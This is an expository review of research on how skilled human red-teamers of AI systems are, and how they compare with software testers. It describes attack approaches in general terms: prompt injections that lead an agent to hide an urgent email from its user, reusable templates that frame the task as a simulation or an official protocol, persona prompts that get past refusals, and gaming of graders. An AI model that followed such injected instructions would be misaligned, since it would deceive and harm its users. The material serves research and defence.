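# What makes human red-teamers of AI systems effective, and whether it can be taught

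## What a human red-teamer does and what counts as success

A human red-teamer tries to make an AI system fail in harmful ways, so that its developers can fix the failures, or at least weigh them, before users or attackers run into them. *How to Improve AI Red Teaming* (2025), from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, traces the name to military war games in which a "red team" played the enemy against a "blue team". Computer security specialists borrowed the term for people who attack an organisation's systems to test them, and AI developers borrowed it from computer security.

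"Red-teaming" has a narrower meaning in AI than in older fields. At the 2024 DEF CON, a large hacker conference, most people CSET staff talked to used "AI red-teaming" to mean testing a language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) by typing prompts into it (CSET, 2024). *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, draws on interviews with 26 people who run or join such exercises. Those with a security background often complained that the label leaves out lessons from older kinds of red-teaming, which also examine an organisation's people and procedures. Even so, most research on AI red-teamers is about people writing inputs for a model and reading its outputs.

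### One session in four steps

In an invented example, a company sells a homework tutor for 14-year-olds, built on a language model that it has instructed to give hints and never the full solution. (Singh and colleagues reprint a very similar example from OpenAI's published rules for its models.) In the problem on the screen, the pupil has to find the sides of a rectangular garden that is 3 metres longer than it is wide and covers 40 square metres. The company hires a former maths teacher to red-team the tutor for an afternoon.

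She decides to start by testing how the tutor handles guesses. The company has surely tried asking for the answer outright, but her own pupils seldom asked outright. They offered a guess and watched her face.

Next she has to provoke the failure. She types that the sides are 6 and 9. The tutor tells her to check by multiplying them. She tries 4 and 7, then another wrong pair, and mentions that she has been stuck for an hour. On the fourth guess the tutor writes out the equation, solves it, and gives her the answer, 5 by 8.

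Then she has to recognise that the output is a failure, which is easy to miss because the maths is right and the tone is kind. A tester who had not read the company's instruction, or who had never taught, might have recorded it as good service.

The red-teamer's last step is to document the failure. One transcript isn't enough, because the model may reply differently next time, so she repeats the conversation in ten fresh chats, gets the full solution in seven, and tries two other problems. She records her exact wording, the model version, the counts, and her view of how much the failure matters (not much, because a child only skips some practice). A developer can then reproduce the failure and later check whether a fix has worked.

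Real exercises divide this work in different ways. Organisers often partly decide where the red team will look by writing a threat model, which describes the system, the people who might misuse it or stumble over its flaws, and the harm that could follow. A CSET survey of red-teaming tools compares this to a bank testing its vault. The bank gives the red team lockpicks if it is worried about burglars, or personnel files if it is worried about people talking their way in. Giving the team the wrong tools can leave the bank with false confidence in its security.

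In *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) write that the company commonly asks outside red-teamers to document the conversation itself, the category of the problem, a risk level, and how they arrived at that level. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel (2025) write that many independent researchers never report the flaws they find, while others tell only one developer when several have the same problem. They want a standard report form.

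A person can be good at one of these steps and poor at another. A skilled attacker might have got the garden's dimensions out of the tutor with a single message and then not thought the result worth reporting. A doctor may see at once that a chatbot's advice on a dose is dangerous but have no idea how to get past a refusal. One practitioner Singh and colleagues interviewed joked that nobody would pay for a medical AI to make it swear. The practitioner was worried about bad advice, and asked, "But then how do I know what is right?"

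Two OpenAI cases show the difference between provoking a failure and noticing one. Red-teamers working on the image generator DALL-E provoked failures by finding "visual synonyms", innocent words for things that look like what the filter blocks. Others, working on the voice features of GPT-4o, came across instances where the model unintentionally imitated the user's voice. Their success probably depended on noticing that something odd had happened and seeing why it mattered.

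### Attacks, graders and rates

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse, and the attacker is the user. In a prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email or a web page. The agent, a model that can take actions as well as write text, then follows those instructions against its user's interest.

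Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, give an example from a public competition. A user asks an AI agent to check for urgent emails. One message in the inbox is a fake advertisement, and the attacker may write part of it. The attack succeeds if the agent marks an email about a critical deadline as read, leaves it out of its summary, and gives the user no hint that anything is wrong.

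A grader, which may be a person, a program or another model, decides whether that happened. In the competition, a program checked whether the agent had taken the forbidden action, and a language model scored the agent's final reply from 0 to 10 on criteria such as concealment, with 7 as the threshold. Of the 41 scenarios, 32 used both graders, 7 only the program and 2 only the model. At DEF CON 2024, a team of human judges worked through the whole weekend to read every submitted report. Model graders are much faster, and more than half of the tools in CSET's survey include them. But model graders also make biased judgments and invent things, so a "success" may sometimes be the grader's mistake.

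The most common measure in this field is the attack success rate, which is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts, under a stated rule for what counts as an attempt and a success. The rate depends heavily on that rule. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, 464 people held 271,588 chats with the target models (the AI systems under attack). They could read a reply before deciding whether to submit it for grading, and they submitted 67,634. Of these, 8,648 succeeded. The attack success rate is therefore 3.2% if every chat counts as an attempt, and 12.8% if only submissions do. Both figures are correct, but anyone comparing one with a figure from another exercise needs to know which definition of an attempt it uses.

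The rate also leaves out severity, which is how much harm a failure could do in use. A hospital assistant that leaks a patient's records once in a thousand chats is a much worse product than the tutor, which failed in seven chats out of ten but harmed hardly anyone. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) reports the criticism that jailbreak researchers chase small gains in attack success rate and neglect the consequences of a successful attack.

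One way to account for severity is to score the user's request and the model's response separately, then judge how serious a finding is from both scores. Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) do this in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, a guide from the data company Scale AI. Using both scores distinguishes a dangerous request that gets a useless answer from one that gets a working answer.

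### Crowds, competitions and invited experts

Most evidence about AI red-teamers comes from three kinds of exercise, and they differ in who turns up.

A developer using a paid crowd hires many ordinary online workers for the same task. In 2022, Anthropic asked crowdworkers to write attacks on its models and let them judge for themselves what was harmful, as Singh and colleagues recount.

An open competition lets anyone enter and pays for results. At the 2023 DEF CON contest, members of the public attacked models from eight developers, looking for 21 kinds of failure. Much of the activity has since moved to Gray Swan, a company that runs contests on its own platform. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one that ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025 and offered $171,800, with separate rewards for the number of successes, speed, and breaking a model first. The prompt-injection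 contest has become a regular event, and Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds from late 2025 to August 2026. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reported a new arena for attacks on AI agents, with $300,000 in prizes. Governments also take part. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a post from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), argues that real attackers keep adapting to their targets, which a fixed list of test prompts cannot do.

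Invited experts are people whom a developer picks for what they know. OpenAI has used them since it launched DALL-E 2 in 2022. Ahmad and colleagues explain that staff first decide which areas matter for a given model; for GPT-4 these included the natural sciences and cybersecurity, while for the image generator DALL-E 3 disinformation and bias counted for more. The company then recruits to match, and the experts may widen or redirect the search. Microsoft's External Red Team Alliance, which Siva Kumar (2026), in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, introduced in July, works with universities, researchers and regional experts. (Developers also use automated attackers, programs or models that write attacks without a person composing each one, such as the GPT-Red system in Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it*.)

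Red-teamers are easiest to compare when a crowd works on one task, though few of them will be specialists. A competition attracts keen attackers and produces huge numbers of attempts, but participants decide whether to enter and which targets to attack. Dziemian and colleagues warn that effort was uneven because people of very different experience could switch between models and scenarios as they liked. Experts find things that a crowd would not recognise, but they are few and may each be doing a different job, so it is hard to tell a better red-teamer from one with an easier assignment.

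### What carries over from software testing

There is little direct evidence about individual AI red-teamers, but two much older trades involve similar work. Software testers look for faults in programs, sometimes through exploratory testing, in which they follow no script and design each test based on what they learned from the last. Penetration testers make authorised attempts to break into a computer system so they can report its weaknesses.

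Several writers think the resemblance is close. Spring and Bawa, in *AI Red Teaming*, a post from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, argue that AI evaluation is a branch of software testing and should build on that field's four decades of experience. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) similarly argues for using the methods of computer security. Sinha and colleagues point out that attackers will use whichever hole is easier to exploit, whether it is in the model or in the ordinary software around it.

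That is a good reason to test the two together, but it is only weak evidence that someone who excels at finding faults in software will also excel at making a language model fail. Whether they will is an empirical question, and the comparison is weaker in at least four places.

The most obvious difference from ordinary software is that a model's outputs vary between runs. At DEF CON 2024, participants had to show that an input was statistically likely to produce the bad output, and a single success did not count. Spring and Bawa reply that ordinary software varies too, citing the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose software flaws led to several deaths in the 1980s. The error was a race condition, in which operations run in the wrong order. Such errors appear unpredictably and are hard to reproduce. This is a fair point, but a race condition is an exception in a program that mostly behaves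 the same way each time, whereas developers commonly build variation into a language model on purpose. A red-teamer's finding is therefore how often an input produces the bad output, and someone has to decide what rate is bad enough to count.

Often there is also no specification, a document that states what the system should do. The organisers at DEF CON had no standard definition of a flaw, so they counted significant departures from the model card, the developer's description of how the model and its safeguards are meant to behave. This is a sensible workaround, but it covers only what the developer thought to write down.

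Even with a specification, harm can be a matter of judgment. People mostly agree that leaking private data is bad and can agree on when it has happened, but they disagree about whether an answer is fair. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people who work with collections of red-team prompts. They make the stronger claim that practitioners construct harmfulness through their choices of prompts, categories and metrics. Disagreement about harm is a practical problem even if one doesn't fully accept that argument. Oathout and colleagues advise organisers to agree on what counts as a violation before testing starts, because the same code can protect a network or break into one. They also count refusing a legitimate request as a failure.

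It is also hard to tell when two findings are the same. In ordinary software a fault usually has a location, so two testers who run into the same faulty line have found one fault. Sinha and colleagues note that with AI models it is often hard to understand why a particular failure occurred, and that many known weaknesses have no fix. If two people get past a refusal with differently worded stories, someone has to decide whether they found one weakness or two. A count of distinct failures found, the natural score for a software tester, depends on that decision.

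The comparison should be most reliable for prompt injection, where an attacker has a goal and a program can often check whether the agent did the forbidden thing. It is least reliable for bias or bad advice, where recognising the failure is a large part of the work.

When a red-teaming exercise finds nothing, the developer has some evidence that the system is safe, but how much depends on how skilled the red-teamers were. CSET's 2025 paper states that red-teaming can prove a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that none does. Coverage, the share of a system's failures that an exercise has found, is unknown in practice because nobody has the full list. One of the people Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed described the possible prompts as a giant space that no one could ever traverse.

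What predicts whether a person will find serious failures? It could be knowledge, search habits, or something about their working conditions. How could anyone measure a red-teamer's skill when graders make mistakes and success rates depend on what counts as an attempt? And if some people are much better at this than others, what does training change?

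## How widely individual testers differ

Red-teamers differ enormously in how much they do. Whether they differ as much in how well they do it is harder to establish.

The Anthropic crowd exercise mentioned above is an early example. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) reports that 324 crowdworkers in the United States made 38,961 attacks between November 2021 and June 2022. About 50 of them made about 80% of the attacks, which works out to roughly 620 each, compared with 28 each for the rest.

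The prompt-injection competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe was even more lopsided. Its top 50 participants, out of 464, made about 88% of the 271,588 attempts. They made around 4,800 attempts each, compared with about 80 for each of the others. The contest lasted three weeks, so the top 50 each averaged more than 200 attempts a day.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts in the 2025 contest on AI agents, but it gives no breakdown by person. The average of about 900 attempts each could mean that all participants were equally active or that a couple of hundred people made most of the attempts.

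### Volume and skill

The top 50 participants in Dziemian and colleagues' study had about 88% of the 8,648 successes, the same as their share of the attempts. If the same 50 people lead both counts (the paper doesn't explain how it ranked them), they succeeded about 3.2% of the time, as did everyone else, and broke more models because they tried more often. Dziemian and colleagues write that a small number of "skilled participants" had a disproportionate influence on the results. Their figures show that the influence was disproportionate, but not that it came from skill.

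That doesn't prove that the two groups were equally good. The busiest participants may have spent weeks on scenarios that nobody else could solve, which would have lowered their success rate. Siegmund, Peitek and colleagues, in *Mastering Variation in Human Studies*, warn of a similar problem in software engineering experiments, where averaging over tasks and people can lead researchers to overrate or underrate individual performance.

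In the Anthropic exercise, the number of attacks a worker submitted is an even worse guide to skill. The company paid most workers between $7.50 and $9.50 for every five conversations they completed. Some found a fill-in-the-blanks request for insults and sent it repeatedly, changing only the insult's target and first letter. Every copy went into the dataset as an attack, so a worker could rank among the most prolific by using a single technique.

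### Estimating one person's effect

A fair comparison of testers' skill has to account for how hard their targets were to attack. Ganguli and colleagues used four kinds of model, each in three sizes. One was a plain language model, another was given a prompt full of examples of good behaviour, and a third was trained with reinforcement learning, which here rewarded harmless and helpful answers. The fourth wrote 16 answers each time and showed the worker only the two that a scoring model rated least harmful. It was the hardest to attack, so a worker who happened to get it often would look less skilled than they were.

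The researchers assigned workers to models at random, without telling them which one they had. They then fitted a linear mixed model, a statistical method that splits every result into parts. In simplified form:

result = average + effect of the target model + effect of the person + noise

Suppose a grader scores the harm in each conversation from 0 to 10, and the average across all conversations is 4. The first step is to calculate how far each target model shifts the score. Conversations with a weakly protected model average 6, so its effect is +2. Conversations with a well-protected model average 2, so its effect is −2.

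The next step is to compare each worker's average score with the score expected against their target. Ana has attacked only the weak model and averages 6.5, while Ben has attacked only the strong one and averages 3.5. The expected score against Ana's target was 6, so her effect is +0.5. The expected score against Ben's target was 2, so his effect is +1.5, which makes him the better attacker despite his much lower raw score.

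Noise is the remaining difference between a single conversation's score and the score predicted from the target and the person. An average over three conversations may be mostly noise. To account for this, a mixed model assumes that people's effects follow a bell curve centred on zero, and it pulls each estimate towards zero, more strongly when there is less data. For someone with *n* attacks, it multiplies the raw effect by *n* / (*n* + *k*), where *k* is the variance of the noise divided by the variance between people. If *k* is 10, Ben's +1.5 shrinks to about +0.35 when it is based on three attacks, but only to about +1.36 with a hundred.

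The full statistical model also adjusted for the platform through which the researchers hired each worker and for how harmful the worker's plan was, since people who ask for worse things may get worse answers. Workers had to write a short description of this plan before each attack. The researchers used another language model to score harm, with lower scores meaning more harm, and gave each conversation the score of its worst reply.

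Ganguli and colleagues found that some workers were particularly effective and others were not. Workers were randomly assigned to models, so the effective ones can't simply have picked the easy models. This makes the study the best evidence here that people differ in their skill at attacking language models.

How much they differ is less clear, because the researchers plotted an estimate for each worker, with a 95% confidence interval, but gave no overall figure for the spread. They mainly wanted to check whether uneven ability had distorted their comparison of the models, and it had not. They also couldn't tell what kind of person did well, because they had collected the attacks anonymously and could not match them to their demographic survey.

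A person's effect in this model also includes anything besides skill that stays the same from one attack to the next, such as a favourite topic. Attempts to get advice on lying or cheating succeeded more often than the other common types, such as attempts to elicit hate speech. Scoring a conversation by its worst reply should also favour people who keep talking, although the researchers found that using the average reply made little difference to their results. The scoring model learned what counts as harmful from the crowd's own choices, probably mostly those of its busiest members. Human reviewers often disagreed about whether an attack had succeeded.

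A bigger limitation is that the model can only compare members of the crowd with one another. In informal red-teaming, Anthropic's staff got harmful output from the reinforcement-learning model by asking it to play a malevolent character. None of the crowd's nearly 39,000 attacks used this approach. The researchers also saw no one attack the models' ability to write code, although the models had been trained partly on code.

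The staff may well have been better red-teamers, but the comparison doesn't establish this, because they also knew the models and nobody counted their attempts. The crowd was told to make the AI say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things", which gave them little reason to try code. Ganguli and colleagues acknowledge that they could have mentioned code in the instructions, but say they left it out to encourage creativity.

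### Attacks that work almost everywhere

A count of successes gives an attack that worked once, on one weak model, the same weight as one that works almost everywhere. To look for attacks that work widely, Dziemian and colleagues used a language model to turn the text of each successful attack into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then linked attacks with very similar lists, kept the groups that covered at least three scenarios, and found five such families.

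| Family, in general terms | Attacks | Scenarios (of 41) | Models (of 13) | People who wrote them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presents the situation as a simulation | 63 | 21 | 9 | 1 |
| Imitates an official protocol | 11 | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Uses layout to make rules look important | 18 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Assigns the agent an invented ethical mode | 6 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Starts harmlessly, then gives a command | 19 | 3 | 9 | 9 |

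Four of the five families each came from a single person, but this is partly a product of the method. The search looked for attacks with nearly the same wording, which is what one would expect when somebody reuses their own template. If five people had the same idea and each wrote it up differently, the search could easily miss it. So the table doesn't show that only four people had ideas this good.

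Stamina alone doesn't explain how one person wrote an attack that worked, with minimal changes, in 21 of the 41 scenarios. Such a discovery can also shift the results of a whole competition. Successes against two of the models, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1, rose sharply at about the time participants found widely reusable attack templates.

Some successful attacks are also worth more because they work on many models. The organisers reran 2,679 successful attacks against all 13 models in the contest and two others. The 44 that had broken Claude Opus 4.5, the hardest model to break, succeeded against the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. But attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5 and worked only 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

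Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack on a well-defended model has to exploit something basic about how many models follow instructions, while simpler tricks work on weak ones. Their sample of forty-four attacks is small, but the 2025 agent contest showed the same asymmetry, and *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* proposes transfer between models as a rough measure of an attack's strength. By that measure, two testers with ten successful attacks each may have contributed very different amounts.

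### Differences between software testers

Software testers are known to differ widely. Mäntylä and Itkonen (2012) write in *More Testers* that researchers comparing testing techniques incidentally found large differences between the testers. People tended to see this as a drawback because it limits how useful any one technique can be.

Testers differ in which faults they find, as well as in how many. Mäntylä and Itkonen cite an experiment by Wood and colleagues in which a single tester found 56.5% of the faults on average, and any two testers together found 73.0%. A second tester would have added nothing if everyone found the same faults, whereas a pair would have found about 81% if each tester had an independent 56.5% chance of finding each fault. The real figure is in between, so testers shared some blind spots but not others. Researchers can calculate these percentages only because the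 programs in such experiments, unlike AI models in ordinary use, contain a known set of faults.

The size of individual differences in software work has also been exaggerated. In a famous result from 1967, the slowest programmer took 28 times as long as the fastest to solve the same task. Prechelt (1999), in *The 28:1 Grant/Sackman legend is misleading*, reanalysed the question with a much larger set of working times and called the number both incorrect and misleading. His data concern programmers' speed, not testers' skill, but any claim that a top red-teamer is fifty times as good as a poor one has a similar weakness. A ratio between the best person and the worst depends on only two people, and it tends to grow as more people take part.

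Researchers know much less about why testers differ. In *A Preliminary Survey of Factors Affecting Software Testers*, Kanij, Merkel and Grundy (2014) concluded that the individual clearly matters, but they relied on testers' opinions, not measured performance. In *An empirical study of the effects of personality on software testing* (2013), the same researchers tested personality as a possible factor in an experiment with students. The wider evidence is limited and contradictory. Mäntylä and Itkonen mention one study in which people with a particular cognitive style tended to find more usability problems, and another in which Myers-Briggs personality types did not explain the differences between software reviewers.

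A count of faults may also favour the wrong people. Mäntylä, Itkonen and Iivonen found in *Who Tested My Software?* that companies were most likely to fix defects reported by developers and least likely to fix those reported by specialist testers. This may be because developers report things they already know how to fix. But it is hard to give testers much credit for findings that a company never acts on.

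### Other explanations for the gaps

Effort accounts for most of the gap between testers in volume, and probably most of the gap in successes. In the prompt-injection contest, successes against each model rose roughly linearly with attempts throughout. But effort partly depends on skill. Early success gives newcomers a good reason to continue, and repeated failure may lead them to quit, so some of the top 50 may have worked so hard because they were good at it.

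Prizes strengthen this effect and also change what people try to do. The 2025 agent contest paid partly for quantity and speed, and entrants could appeal rejected attacks up to a daily limit, so persistence after a rejection could also raise a score. Some entrants looked for gaps in the grading. In one task, the agent was told not to use French, and an entrant beat the automated grader by getting the agent to repeat a single borrowed word a hundred times. This took ingenuity, but it exposed a weakness mainly in the grader rather than in the agent.

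In an open competition, some entrants could do far better than others just by choosing easier targets. In the prompt-injection contest, attempts succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the success rates of two equally skilled people who chose different models could differ 17-fold. The organisers hid the models' names behind random labels, which kept people from choosing by reputation, but anyone could try a few attacks and then switch to whichever model was easier to break. Success also depends on the type of attack. In the 2025 contest, prompt injections succeeded 27.1% of the time, against 5.7% for direct requests. An entrant's success rate therefore means little without a record of which models they attacked and what types of attack they used.

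Copying can make one discovery look like many. Entrants could adapt an attack that had worked on one model for use on the next. The organisers removed only exact duplicates aimed at the same model and scenario, so changing a word was enough to make an attack count again. Nine people contributed to the fifth family in the table, and Dziemian and colleagues note that participants may have converged on similar templates because they already knew the same techniques.

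Luck matters most for entrants who made few attempts. If 100 equally skilled entrants each made 79 attempts, with a 3.2% chance of success every time, about 8 would finish with no successes and about 11 would have five or more, so ranking them would reflect only chance. Someone who makes 4,800 attempts at the same odds can expect about 150 successes, give or take 25, so luck can't explain large differences among the busiest entrants. It can still affect individual successes, because the organisers judged each attack on a single run. When they reran successful attacks against the same model, many failed.

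Researchers could separate lasting skill from luck by splitting each person's attacks in half at random, estimating that person's effect from one half, and checking how well it predicts the other. Anthropic's published dataset includes an anonymous identifier for each worker, so anyone could try this, preferably after removing the fill-in-the-blanks insults. A stricter test would estimate the effect on some models and predict it on the rest, since a developer who hires a red-teamer wants to know how that person will do against an unfamiliar system.

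## How software testers use knowledge to find faults without a script

If some testers are reliably better than others, part of the reason may be what they know. Exploratory testing is a good setting for studying the effects of knowledge, because testers work without a script and must decide for themselves what to try next and what the right result would be.

Suppose a railway's website has a refund calculator, and the company keeps £10 for each cancelled ticket. A tester enters one £60 ticket, expecting a refund of £50, and gets it. She enters two such tickets, expecting £100, and gets £110. The calculator seems to subtract the fee once from the booking's total. If so, it may not check whether the ticket cost more than the fee, so she tries a single £8 ticket. The calculator shows a refund of minus £2.

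The tester forms an expectation, tries something, notices whether the result fits, and uses what she has learned to choose the next test. In scripted testing, someone writes down the inputs and expected results beforehand, and the tester works through the list. A script might well have included two tickets, but this tester thought of the £8 ticket only because she had seen the £110. DevelopSense's *Defect Detection Efficiency*, an undated critique of research on the subject, treats the difference as one of degree. The more exploratory the testing, the sooner a discovery affects what the tester does next.

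### What testers know when they notice a failure

*The Role of the Tester's Knowledge in Exploratory Software Testing* (Itkonen, Mäntylä and Lassenius, 2012) provides the closest look at this loop in real work. The researchers filmed eight professionals at three software companies that made specialist programs, such as 3D modelling tools for structural engineers. In 12 sessions of one to two and a half hours, the testers did their usual work and thought aloud while a researcher sat beside them. They noticed 88 different failures, which the researchers sorted by the main kind of knowledge needed to recognise each one.

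Domain knowledge, which covers the subject matter and the users' work, accounted for 20 of the 88. One tester saw that a program was producing control files for concrete parts, though the files were meant for machines that make steel parts. Another noticed that a filter was selecting parts by the wrong part number, and said it worked "technically correctly, but not as desired". A third realised that the measurements displayed on a drawing looked fine on a small test model but would obscure the drawing in any model of realistic size.

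System knowledge, which is knowledge of how the particular program works and how it has failed before, accounted for 41. When a report showed the date 1.1.1970 instead of a blank, the tester recognised the problem because she had seen it elsewhere in the same program. Other testers noticed that the program labelled a report item as up to date even though refreshing the view changed its contents completely.

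Finding the remaining 27 faults took only generic knowledge of software. They included crashes, error messages and diagrams cut off at the edge of the page, and they were also obvious to the researcher who was watching.

These categories overlap, since testers needed some of each kind of knowledge to find most failures, and one researcher did the main analysis alone. The examples are therefore more informative than the exact share of failures in each category.

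Testers mostly used their knowledge to judge results, but they also used it to decide what to try. One tester knew that customers sometimes upgrade the software halfway through a project, against the company's advice, so he saved a complex model in the old version and opened it in the new one. Anyone could have recognized the resulting failure, but he thought of the test because he knew how customers used the software.

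Testers found 18 of the 88 failures in parts of the program they had not set out to test, often while setting up data or following a hunch. None of these finds depended mainly on domain knowledge. Itkonen and colleagues call them "windfall failures" and suggest that they largely explain why exploratory testing is efficient. That is plausible, but the study had no scripted group for comparison, and testers following scripts also have to set up data, so they might find such failures too.

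The researchers also counted how many conditions had to combine to produce each failure. Of the failures that took domain knowledge to recognise, 80% needed at most one condition, compared with 46% of those that took system knowledge. Someone who knows the users' work may therefore find failures without designing elaborate tests. This conflicts with an older view that unscripted testing might be useful only if the tester is "really expert", which Tinkham and Kaner's *Exploring Exploratory Testing* quotes from a standard guide to software engineering. Five of the eight people in the filmed sessions did not work mainly as testers, though they were experts in the product or its users.

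However, the researchers could count only the failures that the testers found. If the testers missed most of the complicated ones, the failures they did find would look simple no matter how hard the program was to test.

The study also can't show that knowledge separates good testers from poor ones, because managers had picked all eight testers as good. An experiment by Galletta and colleagues on finding errors in spreadsheets, which Itkonen and colleagues summarise, gives better evidence. Knowing accounting or the spreadsheet software helped, but people who knew both did far better than everyone else.

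### Experiments with and without scripts

Three experiments have compared exploring with following a script. All of them used jEdit, a free text editor, and the researchers planted faults in it alongside its real ones.

In 2007, the same three researchers had 79 students test one group of features with a script and another without, for 90 minutes each. The students had written their own scripts beforehand, which took seven hours on average. Itkonen and Mäntylä (2013), in *Are Test Cases Needed?*, repeated the experiment with 51 students and no time limit. Afzal, Ghazi and colleagues (2014), in *An experiment on the effectiveness and efficiency of exploratory testing*, assigned each of their 70 testers to only one method. For those using scripts, the 90 minutes included writing them.

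| | 2007 experiment | Itkonen and Mäntylä | Afzal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers | 79 students | 51 students | 46 students, 24 professionals |
| Hours without a script | 1.5 | 4.6 on average | 1.5 |
| Hours with a script | 8.5, of which 7 writing it | 19.5 on average, of which 14.1 writing it | 1.5, including writing it |
| Faults found per tester, without and with a script | 7.0 and 6.4 | 5.5 and 6.1 | 8.3 and 1.8 |
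| Share of those in the two most serious classes, without and with | No significant difference in severity | 40% and 39% | 45% and 26% |
| False reports per tester, without and with | About twice as many with a script | 1.8 and 2.9 | 0.8 and 1.3 |

(A false report is one that describes a fault that doesn't exist, repeats an earlier report, or makes no sense.)

In the first two experiments, the methods found about the same number of faults. Exploring found slightly more in one and slightly fewer in the other, and neither difference was statistically significant. Itkonen and Mäntylä suggest that the time limit in 2007 kept students from getting the full benefit of their scripts, but chance could also explain a reversal this small.

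The difference in efficiency is much clearer. In the replication, students found roughly four times as many faults per hour without a script as with one, counting the time spent writing scripts. DevelopSense complains that the 2007 paper doesn't mention the seven hours spent writing scripts until its eighth page, and asks what the testers without scripts could have found with seven more hours.

Spending more time exploring may help testers less than one would hope. In the replication, the time students spent exploring had almost no correlation with the number of faults they found (0.03), whereas the time they spent running scripts had a correlation of 0.45. But the students chose their own hours, and those who found faults quickly may have stopped early, so we can't tell from these figures what an extra hour would do for any one student.

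Most of exploratory testing's large advantage in the third experiment may come from the time the scripted group spent writing scripts. Students in the replication spent about 73% of their scripted-testing time on writing. If the testers in Afzal and colleagues' scripted group divided their 90 minutes the same way, they had about 25 minutes left to run tests. At the exploratory group's rate, a tester would find 2.3 faults in 25 minutes, not far from the 1.8 that the scripted group found. The experiment shows that writing a script is a poor use of a short session, but it provides little evidence about whether a finished script helps.

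Lack of time could also explain why the scripted group found a smaller share of serious faults, since people in a hurry tend to write simple tests. The studies also differed in how familiar testers could become with the editor beforehand. The 2007 students could try its ordinary version, while Afzal and colleagues' testers had only the user guide. The presence of professionals is a less likely explanation, because students and professionals both did much better without a script.

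In all three experiments, testers made more false reports when they followed scripts, and the difference was significant in two of them. The third, by Afzal and colleagues, adds little support. Its difference was not significant, and its figures are inconsistent. The overall count is 27 false reports without scripts and 44 with them, but the separate figures for students and professionals add up to 44 for each method. Itkonen and Mäntylä suspect that people following a script report every departure from it separately, without asking what the symptoms mean or whether two of them have the same cause.

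Professionals who tested without a script found a median of nine faults, compared with six for students. That difference was not significant either, but with only 12 professionals using each method, the experiment could easily have missed a real advantage. Afzal and colleagues suggest that the groups performed similarly because everyone knows how a text editor should behave. If so, professionals might have a larger advantage on a program that requires specialist knowledge.

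In all three experiments people wrote their own scripts, so we can't tell from the results how a novice would do with an expert's script. The experiments also covered only the first use of each script. A company can run the same script on every new version without rewriting it, although a test that has already found its fault is mainly useful for checking that the fault hasn't come back.

### Degrees of exploration and what they cost

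Few companies have to choose between complete freedom and a complete script. Ghazi, Petersen and colleagues (2017), in *Exploratory Testing*, describe five levels, which differ in how much the tester receives in advance:

- Freestyle: only the product.
- High exploration: the product and one or more broad goals.
- Medium exploration: goals plus restrictions, such as risks to focus on or tools to use.
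- Low exploration: steps to follow, with the tester choosing the data.
- Fully scripted: both the steps and the data.

In a high-exploration assignment, a tester might be told only to verify that a phone can use a memory card as internal storage. A low-exploration assignment would require the tester to insert the card, set it up as internal storage, copy content to it from a computer, and read that content on the phone. A full script would also specify which content to copy.

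The researchers discussed these levels with 20 people at four companies in Sweden. Participants generally thought that more freedom helped testers find serious and unexpected faults and kept them from getting bored. They were less happy with how hard it is to trace coverage without a list of tests to tick off, since a manager may not know which requirements testers have checked. This matters most for legal requirements and technical standards, where a company has to show that it has checked every item.

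A fault is also harder to reproduce if the tester found it while exploring. Developers want exact steps, but one participant said that when "you focus on the reproducing you lose the exploration". Many students in the replication felt that keeping a log interrupted their testing, and some didn't know which area to test next.

Some participants had seen new team members find faults that everyone else had missed, while others thought a beginner with no script would be "completely lost". Both could be true if newcomers bring fresh expectations but can't always tell whether a surprise is a fault.

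These are opinions, and three of the four companies relied mostly on scripts, so some participants had little experience of the freer levels. A follow-up, *A Decision Support Method for Recommending Degrees of Exploration in Exploratory Testing* (Ghazi, Petersen and colleagues, 2017), also relies on opinion. Seven testers at Ericsson, each with at least 15 years' experience, rated the five levels on 17 factors and divided 100 imaginary dollars among the factors to show which mattered most. The resulting score favoured more exploration than their company was doing. But the score is a weighted sum of the testers' own ratings, and nobody checked whether the recommended mix would find more faults.

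### Knowing that an output is wrong

Every method of testing needs some way to tell a right result from a wrong one, which software researchers call a test oracle. They call the difficulty of finding a reliable one "the oracle problem". Even when a script states the expected result, whoever wrote it had to know what that result should be. People also overlook failures that they could observe. In a 1987 experiment by Basili and Selby, cited by Itkonen and colleagues, participants recognised only 70% of such failures.

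A tester doesn't always need to know the right answer to spot a wrong one. The woman testing the refund calculator may not have known the company's policy on an £8 ticket, but a refund of minus £2 had to be wrong. Testers call a check like this a partial oracle. They can also look for inconsistencies between a result and an earlier version of the program, a similar feature, or what a user would reasonably expect.

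Now suppose the railway replaces its calculator with a chatbot. The tester asks about two £60 tickets, and the chatbot correctly answers that the refund is £100. She repeats the question in 20 new chats, and in three of them it answers £110. She can still use the refund rule as an oracle to identify those three answers as wrong.

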